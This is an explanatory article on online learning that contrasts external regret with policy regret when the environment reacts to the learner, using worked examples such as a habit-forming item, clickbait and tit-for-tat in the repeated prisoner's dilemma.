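# Policy regret and external regret when the environment reacts to the learner

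## Online learning and the standard meaning of regret

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies algorithms which make the same kind of decision repeatedly, receive a reward each time, and adjust as they go. The usual measure of such an algorithm is its regret, the reward it missed by not following some alternative course of action. External regret and policy regret differ when the algorithm's choices change the source of its rewards. External regret, the standard kind, leaves that influence out of the comparison, while policy regret includes it by using the reward the alternative would have earned had the algorithm followed it from the start.

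The problem came from game theory. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces it to James Hannan, who in 1957 studied a player in a repeated game who knows the payoffs and sees every move of the opponent. In 1968, Baños studied the harder case in which the player sees only its own payoff. Computer scientists later discovered the same problem independently.

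### Rounds, rewards and feedback

Suppose a service shows a user either an article or a puzzle each day. The service's algorithm is the learner, and the user is the environment, the general term for whatever sets the rewards. The environment could also be a market, another algorithm or an imagined worst-case opponent. Each day is a round, and each item is an action. The reward is a number between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of the item the user finishes. In general, there are k actions and T rounds. Much of the literature uses losses instead of rewards, but a reward is 1 minus a loss, so results translate directly.

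In every round, the environment first sets a reward for each action, and the learner then draws one action at random, using probabilities computed from what it has seen so far. Under the protocol in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025), the environment may know the learner's algorithm and all the learner's past actions, but it must fix each round's rewards before the learner draws.

The learner needs the random draw to do well against a hostile environment. Without it, the environment could predict the learner's next action, give that action a reward of 0 and give every other action a reward of 1. The learner would then earn nothing in T rounds. With two actions, always playing one of them would have earned at least T/2, because exactly one of the two has a reward of 1 in each round.

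After the draw the learner gets feedback, of which there are two standard types:

- Under *bandit feedback* it sees only the reward of the action it took. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The service is in this position, since it never finds out how the user would have liked the item it did not show.
- Under *full-information feedback* it sees what every action would have paid in that round. Someone who buys one stock each morning can look up the closing prices of all the others in the evening.

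With full information, the learner sees the reward each action would have earned in the current round, given its actual earlier actions. It still doesn't see what those rewards would have been if it had acted differently in earlier rounds.

Total reward is a poor measure of a learner's performance because it also depends on the user. Every algorithm earns zero if the user opens nothing and does well if the user enjoys everything. Without assumptions about how the rewards are generated, no algorithm can guarantee any particular total. But an algorithm can guarantee that it will not fall far behind a comparator, an alternative course of action that faces the same rewards. The usual comparator is one action repeated in every round.

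### External regret

The simplest environment is oblivious: its rewards depend on the round and on the current action, and past actions make no difference. Write rₜ(a) for the reward of action a in round t, and aₜ for the action that the learner takes. Then

external regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ),

where both sums run over the rounds from 1 to T. In words, it is the total that the best single action would have collected, minus the total that the learner did collect. Here are five days of the service:

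| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the article | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Reward of the puzzle | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Item shown | article | article | puzzle | puzzle | article | |
| Reward received | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

The best single action is the article, which would have earned 2.8. The learner received 2.4, so its external regret is 0.4, or 0.08 a day. Picking the better item every day would have earned 3.6, but Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) note in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that no learner can keep its regret small against every possible sequence of actions when the rewards are worst-case. The best single repeated action is a lower standard that a learner can reach.

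An environment is reactive if its rewards may depend on the learner's past actions (the papers mostly use "adaptive" or "nonoblivious"). Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of an algorithm that selects news articles for a website and thereby attracts some readers, repels others, and changes the tastes of those who stay. The reward function takes the whole history of actions as its input, so the reward in round t is rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ). Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that we can still treat the environment as choosing all these functions before the first round. This does not restrict the environment, because each function already contains a response to every possible history.

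External regret now becomes

maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

In each term of the sum, the comparator's action a replaces the learner's action in the current round only, and the earlier actions a₁ to aₜ₋₁ remain the learner's own. For the five days above, the regret is still 0.4, provided that the two upper rows record the reward each item would have produced given the items the user had actually seen. But 2.8 is no longer necessarily the total reward from showing an article every day. Perhaps the article is worth 0.7 on day 5 because the user has just had two days of puzzles. After four articles in a row, the fifth might have been worth 0.1, and a service that showed only articles would then not have received a total reward of 2.8.

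Slivkins calls this comparator the "best-observed arm" (an arm is an action) and concedes that guarantees relative to it are not always satisfactory. He defends them because they are meaningful when the learner's actions hardly affect the best action's total reward, they are useful in proofs about oblivious environments, and game theory depends on them. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain the link to games. In an equilibrium, no player gains by acting differently, *provided that the opponent does not react to the change*, and external regret relies on the same assumption.

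A learner does well by this measure if its regret is sublinear, which means that regret grows more slowly than T and the average regret per round goes to zero. For example, regret of √T is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If the service's regret had kept growing by 0.08 a day indefinitely, it would have been linear. Sublinear regret is commonly called "low regret" or "no regret". A learner can have no regret and still receive almost no reward if every action yields little.

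Because the learner draws at random, its regret is random too, and there are two ways to average it. For expected regret, we find the best comparator in each possible run and then average over the runs. For pseudo-regret, we average over the runs first and then find the best comparator, which never gives a larger figure. In an oblivious environment, a bound on pseudo-regret that holds for every choice of rewards also bounds expected regret, but in a reactive environment it may not, as Auer and Chiang (2016) point out in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*.

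### Hedge and EXP3

Hedge is the classic algorithm for full-information feedback. It keeps a weight for each action and works as follows.

1. Start every action with weight 1.
2. In each round, draw an action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Observe the rewards of all k actions.
4. Multiply each action's weight by exp(η × its reward), where η is a small positive number, the learning rate.

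The weight of an action is therefore the exponential of η times the sum of its past rewards. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) presents the algorithm in this form. After the five days in the table, with η = 1, Hedge would show the article with probability 0.55 and the puzzle with probability 0.45. Hedge favours actions with higher total past rewards, and a higher learning rate η makes this preference stronger.

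The proof of its guarantee tracks the total weight, which starts at k and grows each round by a factor of roughly exp(η × the learner's average reward in that round), with an error of order η². The final total is at least the weight of the best action, which is exp(η × that action's total reward). Taking logarithms and dividing by η shows that the best action's total reward exceeds the learner's by at most (ln k)/η plus a term proportional to ηT. A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to move away from equal weights, and a large η makes the second term large. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives η = √(2 ln k / T) as the best compromise, with an expected regret of at most √(2T ln k). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 118, or 0.012 a round.

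Under bandit feedback the fourth step is impossible, since the learner sees one reward and not k of them. EXP3 (short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation") runs the same scheme on estimates. In the original version by Auer and colleagues, each round goes like this:

1. Compute probabilities from the weights as in Hedge, then mix in a small share γ of purely uniform choice, so that no action's probability drops below γ/k.
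2. Draw an action and receive its reward.
3. Estimate the reward of the drawn action as its actual reward divided by the probability of drawing it. Estimate the reward of every other action as zero.
4. Update the weights with these estimates.

The estimates in the third step are individually inaccurate but correct on average. Suppose an action would give a reward of 0.6 today and EXP3 draws it with probability 0.25. The estimate is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.6, the true reward. The uniform share keeps the learner trying every action, including one that started badly and has since improved.

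With a suitable γ, Auer and colleagues bound the regret by 2.63√(Tk ln k). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi reach √(2Tk ln k) with a version that drops the uniform share and estimates losses. Compared with Hedge's bound, this has an extra factor of √k because the learner sees only one reward per round. The factor hardly matters with two actions, where the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 167. With 100 actions, the bound is about 3,035, compared with 303 for Hedge. Little of this gap is due to flaws in EXP3, since Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also show that for any learner there are rewards that force a regret of at least √(Tk)/20. Some action gets no more than T/k trials, which is too few to tell whether it gives a reward half the time or about √(k/T) more often. Missing that advantage for T rounds adds about √(Tk) to the regret.

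These guarantees also hold in reactive environments, as long as regret is external. By the time EXP3 draws its action in round t, the environment has already set that round's rewards in response to earlier actions. The estimate is therefore correct on average for the rewards that follow this particular history. Auer and colleagues already calculate it this way, averaging over the draw in round t and taking the choices of the first t − 1 rounds as given. The argument about total weight works for any bounded list of rewards, however they were generated. This generality is needed even when the user is oblivious, because, as Slivkins observes, the copy of Hedge inside EXP3 still faces a reactive sequence, since the estimates it receives depend on its own earlier draws.

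Summing over the rounds gives, for each action a, the average of Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a), which is the comparator term in external regret. The argument never uses the reward that action a would have given after a different history, and EXP3 collects no data on that reward.

Arora and colleagues, who define regret as pseudo-regret, quote a bound of √(7Tk log k) for EXP3 against any reactive environment. For expected regret, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi obtain a bound of the same order with Exp3.P, a variant that controls the variance by estimating rewards slightly too high. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) caution in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that results like these "can be easily misunderstood". A bound of order √T against "adaptive adversaries" concerns only external regret, though it sounds like a guarantee for a learner whose actions have consequences.

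### A ladder of environments

Reactive environments range from a broker who charges a commission to a customer who never forgives a mistake. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues classify environments by how much of the learner's past can affect the current reward. An environment has memory m if the reward depends on at most the current action and the m actions before it. Formally, rₜ takes the same value for any two histories that agree on the current action and the m actions before it.

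| Environment | What today's reward may depend on | Everyday instance |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Today's action | A small investor who holds one stock at a time and trades too little to move any price |
| Switching costs | Today's action, less a fixed charge if it differs from yesterday's | The same investor, with a broker who takes a commission on each change of stock |
| Memory 1 | Today's and yesterday's actions, in any combination | A diner who enjoys a curry less on the day after a curry |
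| Memory m | Today's action and the m actions before it | Shoppers who hold out for a discount if the shop has offered one in the past m weeks |
| Unlimited memory | Every action since the first round | A subscriber who cancels after one bad week and never comes back |

An oblivious environment has memory 0. Switching costs are a special case of memory 1, in which yesterday's action matters only if it differs from today's. The diner example falls outside this special case because it penalizes repeating an action. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues set the switching cost at 1, so a reward can fall as low as −1 and the bounds need a slightly wider range. Memory m also covers simple delays, such as when an advertisement brings in buyers m days after it runs.

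The user of the two-item service could belong in any row of this table. A user who tires of seeing the same kind of item twice in succession has memory 1, and one whose reading habits shift permanently after a month of puzzles has unlimited memory. EXP3's external regret bound is of order √(Tk log k) in every row, because external regret compares actions only on the history that the learner produced. The achievable rate for policy regret ranges from √T in the first row to no sublinear guarantee in the last.

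## Policy regret and the comparison it makes

External regret compares the learner with something no learner could do. Arora and colleagues describe the situation as a peculiar one, in which the environment reacts to the actions the learner took while the learner secretly collects the rewards of different actions. In 2012 they proposed policy regret, which pairs the comparator with the reactions that the comparator itself would have caused. For one repeated action, the two definitions are

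external regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(**a₁, …, aₜ₋₁**, a) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(**a, …, a**, a) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

External regret and policy regret differ only in the history that precedes the comparator's action in round t, shown in bold. For external regret, this is the learner's own history, and for policy regret, it is t − 1 copies of the action a.

In an oblivious environment the reward does not depend on the history, so both comparator terms reduce to Σₜ rₜ(a) and the two regrets are equal. Feng and Loh (2018) point out in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* that any lower bound on external regret in oblivious environments is therefore also a lower bound on policy regret. One example is the bound of √(Tk)/20 for bandit feedback. Oblivious environments are a special case of reactive ones, so no learner with bandit feedback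 can guarantee policy regret below this bound in reactive environments either.

Policy regret is simpler than external regret in that its expected regret and pseudo-regret are equal. The learner's random draws don't affect the comparator's total Σₜ rₜ(a, …, a), so the best repeated action is the same in every run, and averaging over the runs before or after finding it gives the same result.

### A habit-forming item

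Suppose that in each of 1,000 rounds, a service shows one of two items. The plain item always gives a reward of 0.6. The habit-forming item gives 0.9 if the service showed it in each of the three previous rounds, and 0.3 otherwise, so this environment has memory 3. One service always shows the plain item, and another always shows the habit-forming item.

| | Always plain | Always habit-forming |
|---|---|---|
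| Reward earned | 600 | 898.2 |
| Plain item, given the service's actual history | 600 | 600 |
| Habit-forming item, given the service's actual history | 300 | 898.2 |
| External regret | 0 | 0 |
| Plain item, shown from the start | 600 | 600 |
| Habit-forming item, shown from the start | 898.2 | 898.2 |
| Policy regret | 298.2 | 0 |

The total of 898.2 comes from three rounds at 0.3 and 997 rounds at 0.9. The user of the first service never forms the habit, so on any given day the habit-forming item would have earned only 0.3, and the service was right not to show it that day. External regret adds up these daily comparisons over 1,000 days, so it is zero for the first service. It is also zero for the second service, which earned almost 50% more. Of the two measures, only policy regret distinguishes the services.

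An algorithm designed to minimize external regret will usually end up like the first service. If Hedge starts with equal probabilities, three habit-forming items in a row come up one time in eight, and the habit-forming item's average reward is 0.375. The plain item gives a reward of 0.6, so the weight of the habit-forming item falls, runs of three become rarer, and its average reward falls further towards 0.3. The habit-forming item would have the higher average reward only if Hedge were already showing it with a probability above about 0.79.

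External regret can also be larger than policy regret. Suppose rice is always worth 0.5 to a diner, while curry is worth 0.9 unless he ate curry the day before, in which case it is worth 0.3. If he eats rice for 1,000 days, he earns 500. Curry would have been worth 0.9 on each of those days, so his external regret is 400. But eating curry every day would have earned only 300.6, so his policy regret is 0.

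### The choice of comparator

The diner could have earned 700 by alternating curry and rice, which is 200 more than the best single dish earns, so alternating would have given a policy regret of −200. A policy regret of zero means only that the learner matched the best course of action in the comparator class, the set of alternatives we choose to consider. The definition doesn't specify this class. Arora and colleagues start with constant actions and then consider larger classes.

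One larger class contains every sequence of actions with at most s switches, where s stays fixed as T grows. Policy regret gives such a sequence y₁, …, y_T the total Σₜ rₜ(y₁, …, yₜ), so the rewards after a switch still depend on the sequence's own earlier actions. Suppose the comparator shows the plain item for 500 rounds and then the habit-forming item for 500. It earns 0.3 per round for the first three rounds after the switch, while the habit forms, and 748.2 in total. If the service always shows the plain item, external regret evaluates the same sequence using the service's history and gives it a total of 450.

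Another class consists of changes to what the learner itself did. An action transformation φ is a rule that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one. *Internal regret* considers rules that replace one particular action with another wherever it occurs and leave the rest alone. *Swap regret* considers all rules, so each action can have its own replacement. If every action has the same replacement, we are back to one repeated action. The standard versions apply the rule to the current action only, and the policy versions apply it to the history as well:

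standard: maxᵩ Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, φ(aₜ)) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy: maxᵩ Σₜ rₜ(φ(a₁), …, φ(aₜ)) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

Suppose a service shows the habit-forming item three times, then the plain item once, and repeats this for 1,000 rounds. The plain item always breaks the habit just as it forms, and the service earns 375. Exchanging the two items would have earned 675 by the standard calculation: 750 plain items at 0.6, and 250 habit-forming items at 0.9, because three habit-forming items came before each of those rounds in the original sequence. That gives a standard swap regret of 300. But a service that had actually exchanged the items would have shown three plain items before each habit-forming one, and earned 525. The best rule for policy swap regret always shows the habit-forming item, which earns 898.2, so policy swap regret is 523.2.

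Comparators can also react to the history, as the alternating diner does by eating curry unless he had curry yesterday. Reinforcement learning, which studies learners whose actions change the state of their surroundings, usually compares a learner with all such rules. With two items and memory 3, there are eight possible recent histories and 2⁸ = 256 rules that assign an item to each history. With ten items, there are 1,000 recent histories and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ rules. Maillard and Munos studied comparators that depend on the history in 2010. According to Arora and colleagues, this work uses the standard definition of regret, which makes its bounds hard to interpret, and both the bounds and the running time grow exponentially with m.

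Low regret against a larger class of comparison policies is more informative and harder to achieve. Most results on policy regret compare the learner with constant actions, so a learner can have low policy regret and still earn much less than a simple rule would. In the diner's case, always eating rice has zero policy regret but earns 200 less than alternating.

### Why feedback does not reveal the comparator's reward

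To compute policy regret, we need rₜ(a, …, a), the reward for playing a in round t after playing it in all t − 1 earlier rounds. This reward is counterfactual unless the learner has played a in every round so far. Bandit feedback gives the learner rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ), and full-information feedback gives it rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) for every a. With two actions, the reward function in round 11 has 2,048 values, one for each sequence of 11 actions. The learner sees one of them under bandit feedback and two under full information, for sequences that differ only in the last action.

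With full information, the service that always shows the plain item learns every day what reward the habit-forming item would have given. That reward is 0.3 on all 1,000 days. Neither the service nor an analyst who later studied the complete log could tell from it that the item could ever give 0.9, although the log is enough to compute external regret exactly.

The feedback matches the comparator's reward in some rounds. If the environment has memory m and the learner has taken action a in each of the last m rounds, the reward of a in the current round is what the comparator that always plays a would have received. The learner can therefore learn about a comparator by imitating it for more than m rounds. The learner gives up reward if that comparator does badly, and it can't imitate two comparators at the same time.

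Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use this limitation to construct an environment in which full information doesn't help the learner. In each round both actions give the same reward, which depends only on the two previous actions. Seeing the other action's reward therefore adds nothing, and the full-information problem is as hard as the bandit problem. External regret is exactly zero whatever the learner does, because changing the current action never changes the current reward.

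Full information is enough when the learner already knows how the environment reacts. Switching costs are the simplest case. The learner knows the cost of a switch, so it can add that cost back to the reward of each action that differs from its previous one. From the second round on, this gives the comparator's reward, because the comparator never switches. A habit is harder because the learner doesn't know beforehand that the user will form one, or how long it will take.

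### Earlier versions of the idea

Arora and colleagues write that the literature had largely overlooked the problem with external regret, and credit two earlier groups with addressing it. One group, from information theory, was Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues. Their paper *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory* (2002) studied losses that depend on past actions as well as the current one, motivated by actions with long-term effects and by the added loss from switching actions. They measured how much more their method lost than the best of a set of reference strategies, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues confirm that this is the same quantity as policy regret. With finitely many reference strategies, the excess loss per round was at most of order n^(−1/3) after n rounds, compared with n^(−1/2) for losses without memory. After 1,000 rounds, n^(−1/3) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is about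 0.03.

Merhav and colleagues also used finite-state strategies as comparators. A finite-state strategy is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that chooses each action based on its current state. They found that important properties of these strategies no longer hold when losses have memory, and that the most suitable comparators were an infinite family of machines that choose at random. They studied full-information feedback and, according to Arora and colleagues, did not explicitly state what is wrong with the usual definition of regret.

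In 2003, de Farias and Megiddo argued in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that minimizing regret makes sense only if the environment's choices do not depend on the learner's. Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against any fixed list of the opponent's moves, constant defection is the best response. A learner that minimizes external regret therefore learns to defect, and the opponent defects in return. De Farias and Megiddo observe that the learner would regret this very much if it were later told the opponent's strategy.

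Their own algorithm chooses among "experts", which are strategies that recommend an action in each round. It follows the chosen expert for a whole phase, and each new phase with the same expert is one round longer than the last. It evaluates an expert using only the rewards received while following that expert. Applied to the two items, this method would eventually reveal the habit. If a phase of n habit-forming items follows a run of plain ones, its average reward is 0.9 − 1.8/n for n of at least 3. This is higher than the plain item's reward when n exceeds 6.

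De Farias and Megiddo compare the algorithm's long-run average reward with two quantities. The first is the best average reward that any expert achieved during the phases in which the algorithm followed it. The algorithm does at least this well, with no assumptions about the opponent. The second is the average reward that the best expert would have achieved had the algorithm followed it exclusively, which is close to the comparison in policy regret. The guarantee for this second quantity requires the opponent to be "flexible", meaning that an expert's average reward over a long run approaches the same value whatever happened before the run started.

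The original algorithm explores very slowly. In phase i it tries a random expert with probability 1/i and otherwise follows the expert with the best average so far. If the plain item takes an early lead, the habit-forming item needs about ten separate phases before its overall average passes 0.6, because the short early phases pull the average down. The expected number of phases spent on the habit-forming item reaches ten only after hundreds of millions of phases in all. In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004), de Farias and Megiddo showed that the number of phases the original algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the accuracy required, and that reducing exploration more slowly makes the growth polynomial. If the algorithm explores with probability 1/√i, the expected number reaches ten after about 115 phases.

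The 2004 paper also distinguishes two kinds of decision. A driver who picks a route each morning has a negligible effect on future traffic, so the driver only has to predict it. An airline that sets its fares influences its competitors' fares, so its problem also involves control. For problems like the airline's, de Farias and Megiddo define the value of an expert as the highest long-run average reward it can secure whatever the starting point. Formally, a value μ is achievable if, after every possible history, the expected average reward over the next s rounds is at least μ − c/s^τ for some constant c. They call the highest such μ the expert's τ-value. The habit-forming item has a value of 0.9, with c = 1.8 and τ = 1, and the plain item has a value of 0.6.

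Here the two values match what each item would earn per round in the long run if the service showed nothing else. They do not match in environments where the learner can't recover from a mistake. Once a subscriber has cancelled for good, every expert earns nothing, so every expert has a value of zero. By this measure, a learner that drives the subscriber away in the first week does as well as the best expert. De Farias and Megiddo defend the definition by arguing that in some environments no non-trivial learning algorithm can avoid fatal mistakes, so these mistakes are not necessarily a weakness of the algorithm.

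*Combining expert advice in reactive environments*, a 2006 journal article, developed the approach further. Arora and colleagues call it the work closest to their own but find the results hard to compare, because it uses a different formal measure instead of regret. It also assumes that a learner can estimate the true value of any constant action, at any point, by repeating the action for long enough. Policy regret makes no such assumption. Its comparator starts in round 1, when the subscriber is still there, so policy regret includes everything the learner lost by driving the subscriber away. For that reason, no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret in every reactive environment.

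## When low regret of one kind rules out the other

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that a learner with low policy regret need not have low external regret. The paper acknowledges that one could expect otherwise. Policy regret looks like the stricter measure, because learners can guarantee sublinear external regret in every reactive environment but not sublinear policy regret.

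The diner who eats rice every day is a small counterexample, with a policy regret of 0 and an external regret of 400. But he can avoid the problem by alternating curry and rice, which gives him a policy regret of −200 and an external regret of −100. The conflict is more serious in environments where every sequence of actions has linear regret of one kind or the other, and these environments can be very simple.

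### The bait example

In each of 1,000 rounds, a service shows a user either a plain item or bait, such as an article whose headline promises more than the text delivers. Bait always gets slightly more attention than a plain item would have got in the same round. But a user who has just seen bait pays much less attention to the next item, whether it is plain or bait.

| | Reward of the plain item | Reward of bait |
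|---|---|---|
| After a plain item | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| After bait | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The first round counts as following a plain item. The reward depends only on the current and previous items, so this environment has memory 1.

| | Always plain | Always bait |
|---|---|---|
| Reward earned | 600 | 300.4 |
| Plain item, given the service's actual history | 600 | 200.4 |
| Bait, given the service's actual history | 700 | 300.4 |
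| External regret | 100 | 0 |
| Plain item, shown from the start | 600 | 600 |
| Bait, shown from the start | 300.4 | 300.4 |
| Policy regret | 0 | 299.6 |

Policy regret and external regret rank the services in opposite order, and mixing the items doesn't make both low. To see why, let b be the number of rounds in which a service shows bait.

1. After any history, bait pays 0.1 more than the plain item. The best comparator for external regret is therefore always bait, and the service falls 0.1 behind it in every round in which it shows the plain item. External regret is exactly 0.1(T − b).
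2. Each bait item adds 0.1 to its own round and takes 0.4 from the next one. The service therefore earns 0.6T − 0.3b, plus 0.4 if the very last item is bait. Always showing the plain item earns 0.6T, so policy regret is at least 0.3b − 0.4.
3. Adding three times the external regret to the policy regret cancels b:

3 × external regret + policy regret ≥ 0.3T − 0.4.

The right side of the inequality grows in proportion to T, so the two regrets can't both be sublinear. The inequality holds for every sequence of items, so it also holds on average for a service that draws its items at random. A service that keeps its external regret below 0.01 a round must show bait more than 90% of the time, and its policy regret is then at least about 0.27 a round.

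This proof doesn't depend on feedback or learning, so a service that knew all four rewards in advance would face the same choice. Hedge, with the learning rate recommended for 1,000 rounds, would show bait about 820 times. Its external regret would be about 18, well below its guaranteed maximum of 37, but it would earn about 354 when it could have earned 600.

The habit-forming item caused no such conflict, because always showing it gave zero regret of both kinds. A repeated action has zero external regret only if it is the best choice *given the history that repeating it creates*. The habit-forming item passes this test, since after three showings its reward is 0.9 and the plain item's is 0.6. In the bait example, the plain item fails the test, since bait has a higher reward after a run of plain items. An environment can force a conflict only if its best repeated action fails the test, but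 failing is not sufficient, as the diner's rice shows. The size of the later harm also matters. If bait reduced the next round's reward by less than 0.1, always showing bait would be best by both measures.

### The incompatibility theorem

Theorem 3.2 of the 2018 paper states that there are reward functions, each depending on a fixed number of recent actions, for which any sequence of actions with sublinear policy regret has linear external regret, and any sequence with sublinear external regret has linear policy regret.

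The construction in the paper's appendix has two actions, 1 and 0. If the learner's last two actions were both 1, then playing 1 again pays 1/2 and playing 0 pays 1. In every other situation both actions pay 0. A learner that plays 0 at the right moment thus doubles its reward for that round and receives nothing in the next two. With the first two rounds paying nothing, 1,000 rounds give:

| Sequence | Reward | External regret | Policy regret |
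|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 499 | 499 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, repeated | 333 | 0 | 166 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 499 |

The first case in the proof is a sequence with sublinear policy regret. Always playing 1 earns about T/2, so this sequence must earn nearly as much. Each well-timed 0 gains 1/2 at once but loses 1/2 in each of the next two rounds, for a net loss of 1/2. The sequence can therefore contain only a sublinear number of 0s, so nearly every round follows two 1s. In each of those rounds, playing 0 would have earned the learner 1/2 more, so external regret is close to T/2.

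If a sequence has sublinear external regret, the learner must nearly always play 0 after two 1s in a row, because another 1 would earn 1/2 less than the comparator. Two rounds without reward follow each such 0. At most about one round in three can therefore give a reward of 1, so the learner earns at most about T/3 and its policy regret is at least about T/6. Arora and colleagues conclude in their proof that the learner's reward must be sublinear. That is too strong, as the second row of the table shows, but the gap between T/3 and T/2 is enough to prove the theorem.

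The main text of the paper sketches a symmetric version of the construction, in which switching after *any* two equal actions pays 1. A learner facing that version could repeat 0, 0, 1, 1 and collect 1 in every other round. This matches the best repeated action, and neither regret grows. The appendix rules this out by making rewards depend only on 1s.

The 2018 paper suggests that such sequences may not arise in practice, where the environment usually pursues its own interests and has no wish to inflict regret on the learner, and it proves that the conflict disappears between certain kinds of learner. But self-interest alone does not remove the conflict. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove the same incompatibility for a spam filter whose senders care only about reaching the inbox. In each round the learner commits to a filter, and the sender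 sees it and adjusts the email's measured features by a distance of at most 0.1. In their example, the learner has two filters with these error rates:

| | On emails adjusted to filter A | On emails adjusted to filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 20% | 90% |
| Filter B | 5% | 25% |

External regret is calculated by running the other filter on the emails the senders actually sent. A learner that always uses A makes errors on 20% of emails, while B would have made errors on 5% of the same emails, so external regret is 0.15T. If the learner switches to B, the senders adjust and its error rate rises to 25%. External regret is now zero, even though the learner makes more errors than before. Chen and colleagues use the term "Stackelberg regret" when the comparison lets the senders adjust to the other filter, after Stackelberg games, in which one side commits first and the other responds. It is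 the counterpart of policy regret for reactions that come within the same round. Always using B has a Stackelberg regret of 0.05T, because always using A would give an error rate of 20%.

### Cooperation with tit-for-tat

The repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat has the same structure as the bait example, with defection as the bait. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 0.6 each if both players cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Tit-for-tat copies the learner's previous move, so a learner that has just cooperated gets 0.6 by cooperating again or 1 by defecting. A learner that has just defected gets 0 by cooperating or 0.2 by defecting again.

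Over 1,000 rounds, constant cooperation earns 600. Defection would have earned 1 in each round if the opponent had kept cooperating, so the external regret of constant cooperation is 400. Its policy regret is 0, because constant defection would have earned only 200.8 (1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the others). Constant defection has an external regret of 0 and a policy regret of 399.2.

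The same conflict arises for other sequences of moves. Whatever the history, each cooperative move earns at least 0.2 less than defecting would have earned in that round, so external regret is at least 0.2 times the number of cooperative moves. Compared with constant cooperation, the first defection in a run gains 0.4, each further defection loses 0.4, and the return to cooperation loses 0.6. Policy regret is therefore at least 0.2 times the number of defections, minus 0.6 if the learner is still defecting in the last round and so avoids the loss from returning. Together, the two regrets are at least 0.2T − 0.6.

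A learner that always cooperates with tit-for-tat does nearly as well as any strategy could, unlike the diner who always eats rice. Liu and colleagues show that no strategy beats constant cooperation by more than 0.4, which is the gain from defecting in the last round.

An algorithm that guarantees sublinear external regret must give up nearly all the gains from cooperation, whereas de Farias and Megiddo report that their algorithm can induce cooperation in this game. Tit-for-tat earns 0.6 a round when the learner does and is also worse off when the learner turns to defection, so it is not a malicious opponent.

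### Lowering the comparator's reward

Regret is the comparator's total reward minus the learner's, so a learner can reduce it by earning more or by acting so that the comparator's total falls. In 2012, Arora and colleagues called the second way cheating and described such an algorithm as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". They imagined an action to which the environment always responds by making every action worthless in the next round. A learner that plays this action in every round earns nothing from round 2 on. Every comparator evaluated on that history also earns nothing from round 2 on, so external regret stops growing after the first round.

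The bait example contains a milder version of this conflict. If a service switches from always showing the plain item to always showing bait, its reward falls from 600 to 300.4. External regret still improves, from 100 to 0, because the best comparator's total falls further, from 700 to 300.4. The comparator for policy regret earns 600 whatever the service does, so the switch raises policy regret from 0 to 299.6, and the service can lower it only by earning more.

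This is a sound objection to using external regret as a score, because anyone who ranked the two services by external regret would choose the worse one. But it needs a qualification as an account of what standard algorithms do. Hedge moves towards whichever action has the higher reward in the current round, whether or not that action hurts its comparators. In the bait example, that action happens to do the damage. Without the immediate gain of 0.1, Hedge would have no tendency to favour either bait or plain items, however much harm each bait item did to later rounds.

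### The case for external regret

Each term in the external regret sum is the gain from acting differently in one round only. In the last round this is the whole gain, because the change can't reduce any later reward. Bait then adds 0.1, and defection against tit-for-tat adds 0.4. The same is true in any round if nobody can observe the change and respond to it. But adding up a thousand such terms doesn't give the gain from making a thousand changes, because the environment would have reacted to the first one.

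A second advantage of external regret is that a service can estimate it from ordinary records. Under bandit feedback, the service can add up EXP3's estimates of bait's reward to find roughly what bait would have earned on its actual history, without a theory of how users react. To estimate policy regret, the service must either imitate the comparator for a long time or make an assumption about how users react.

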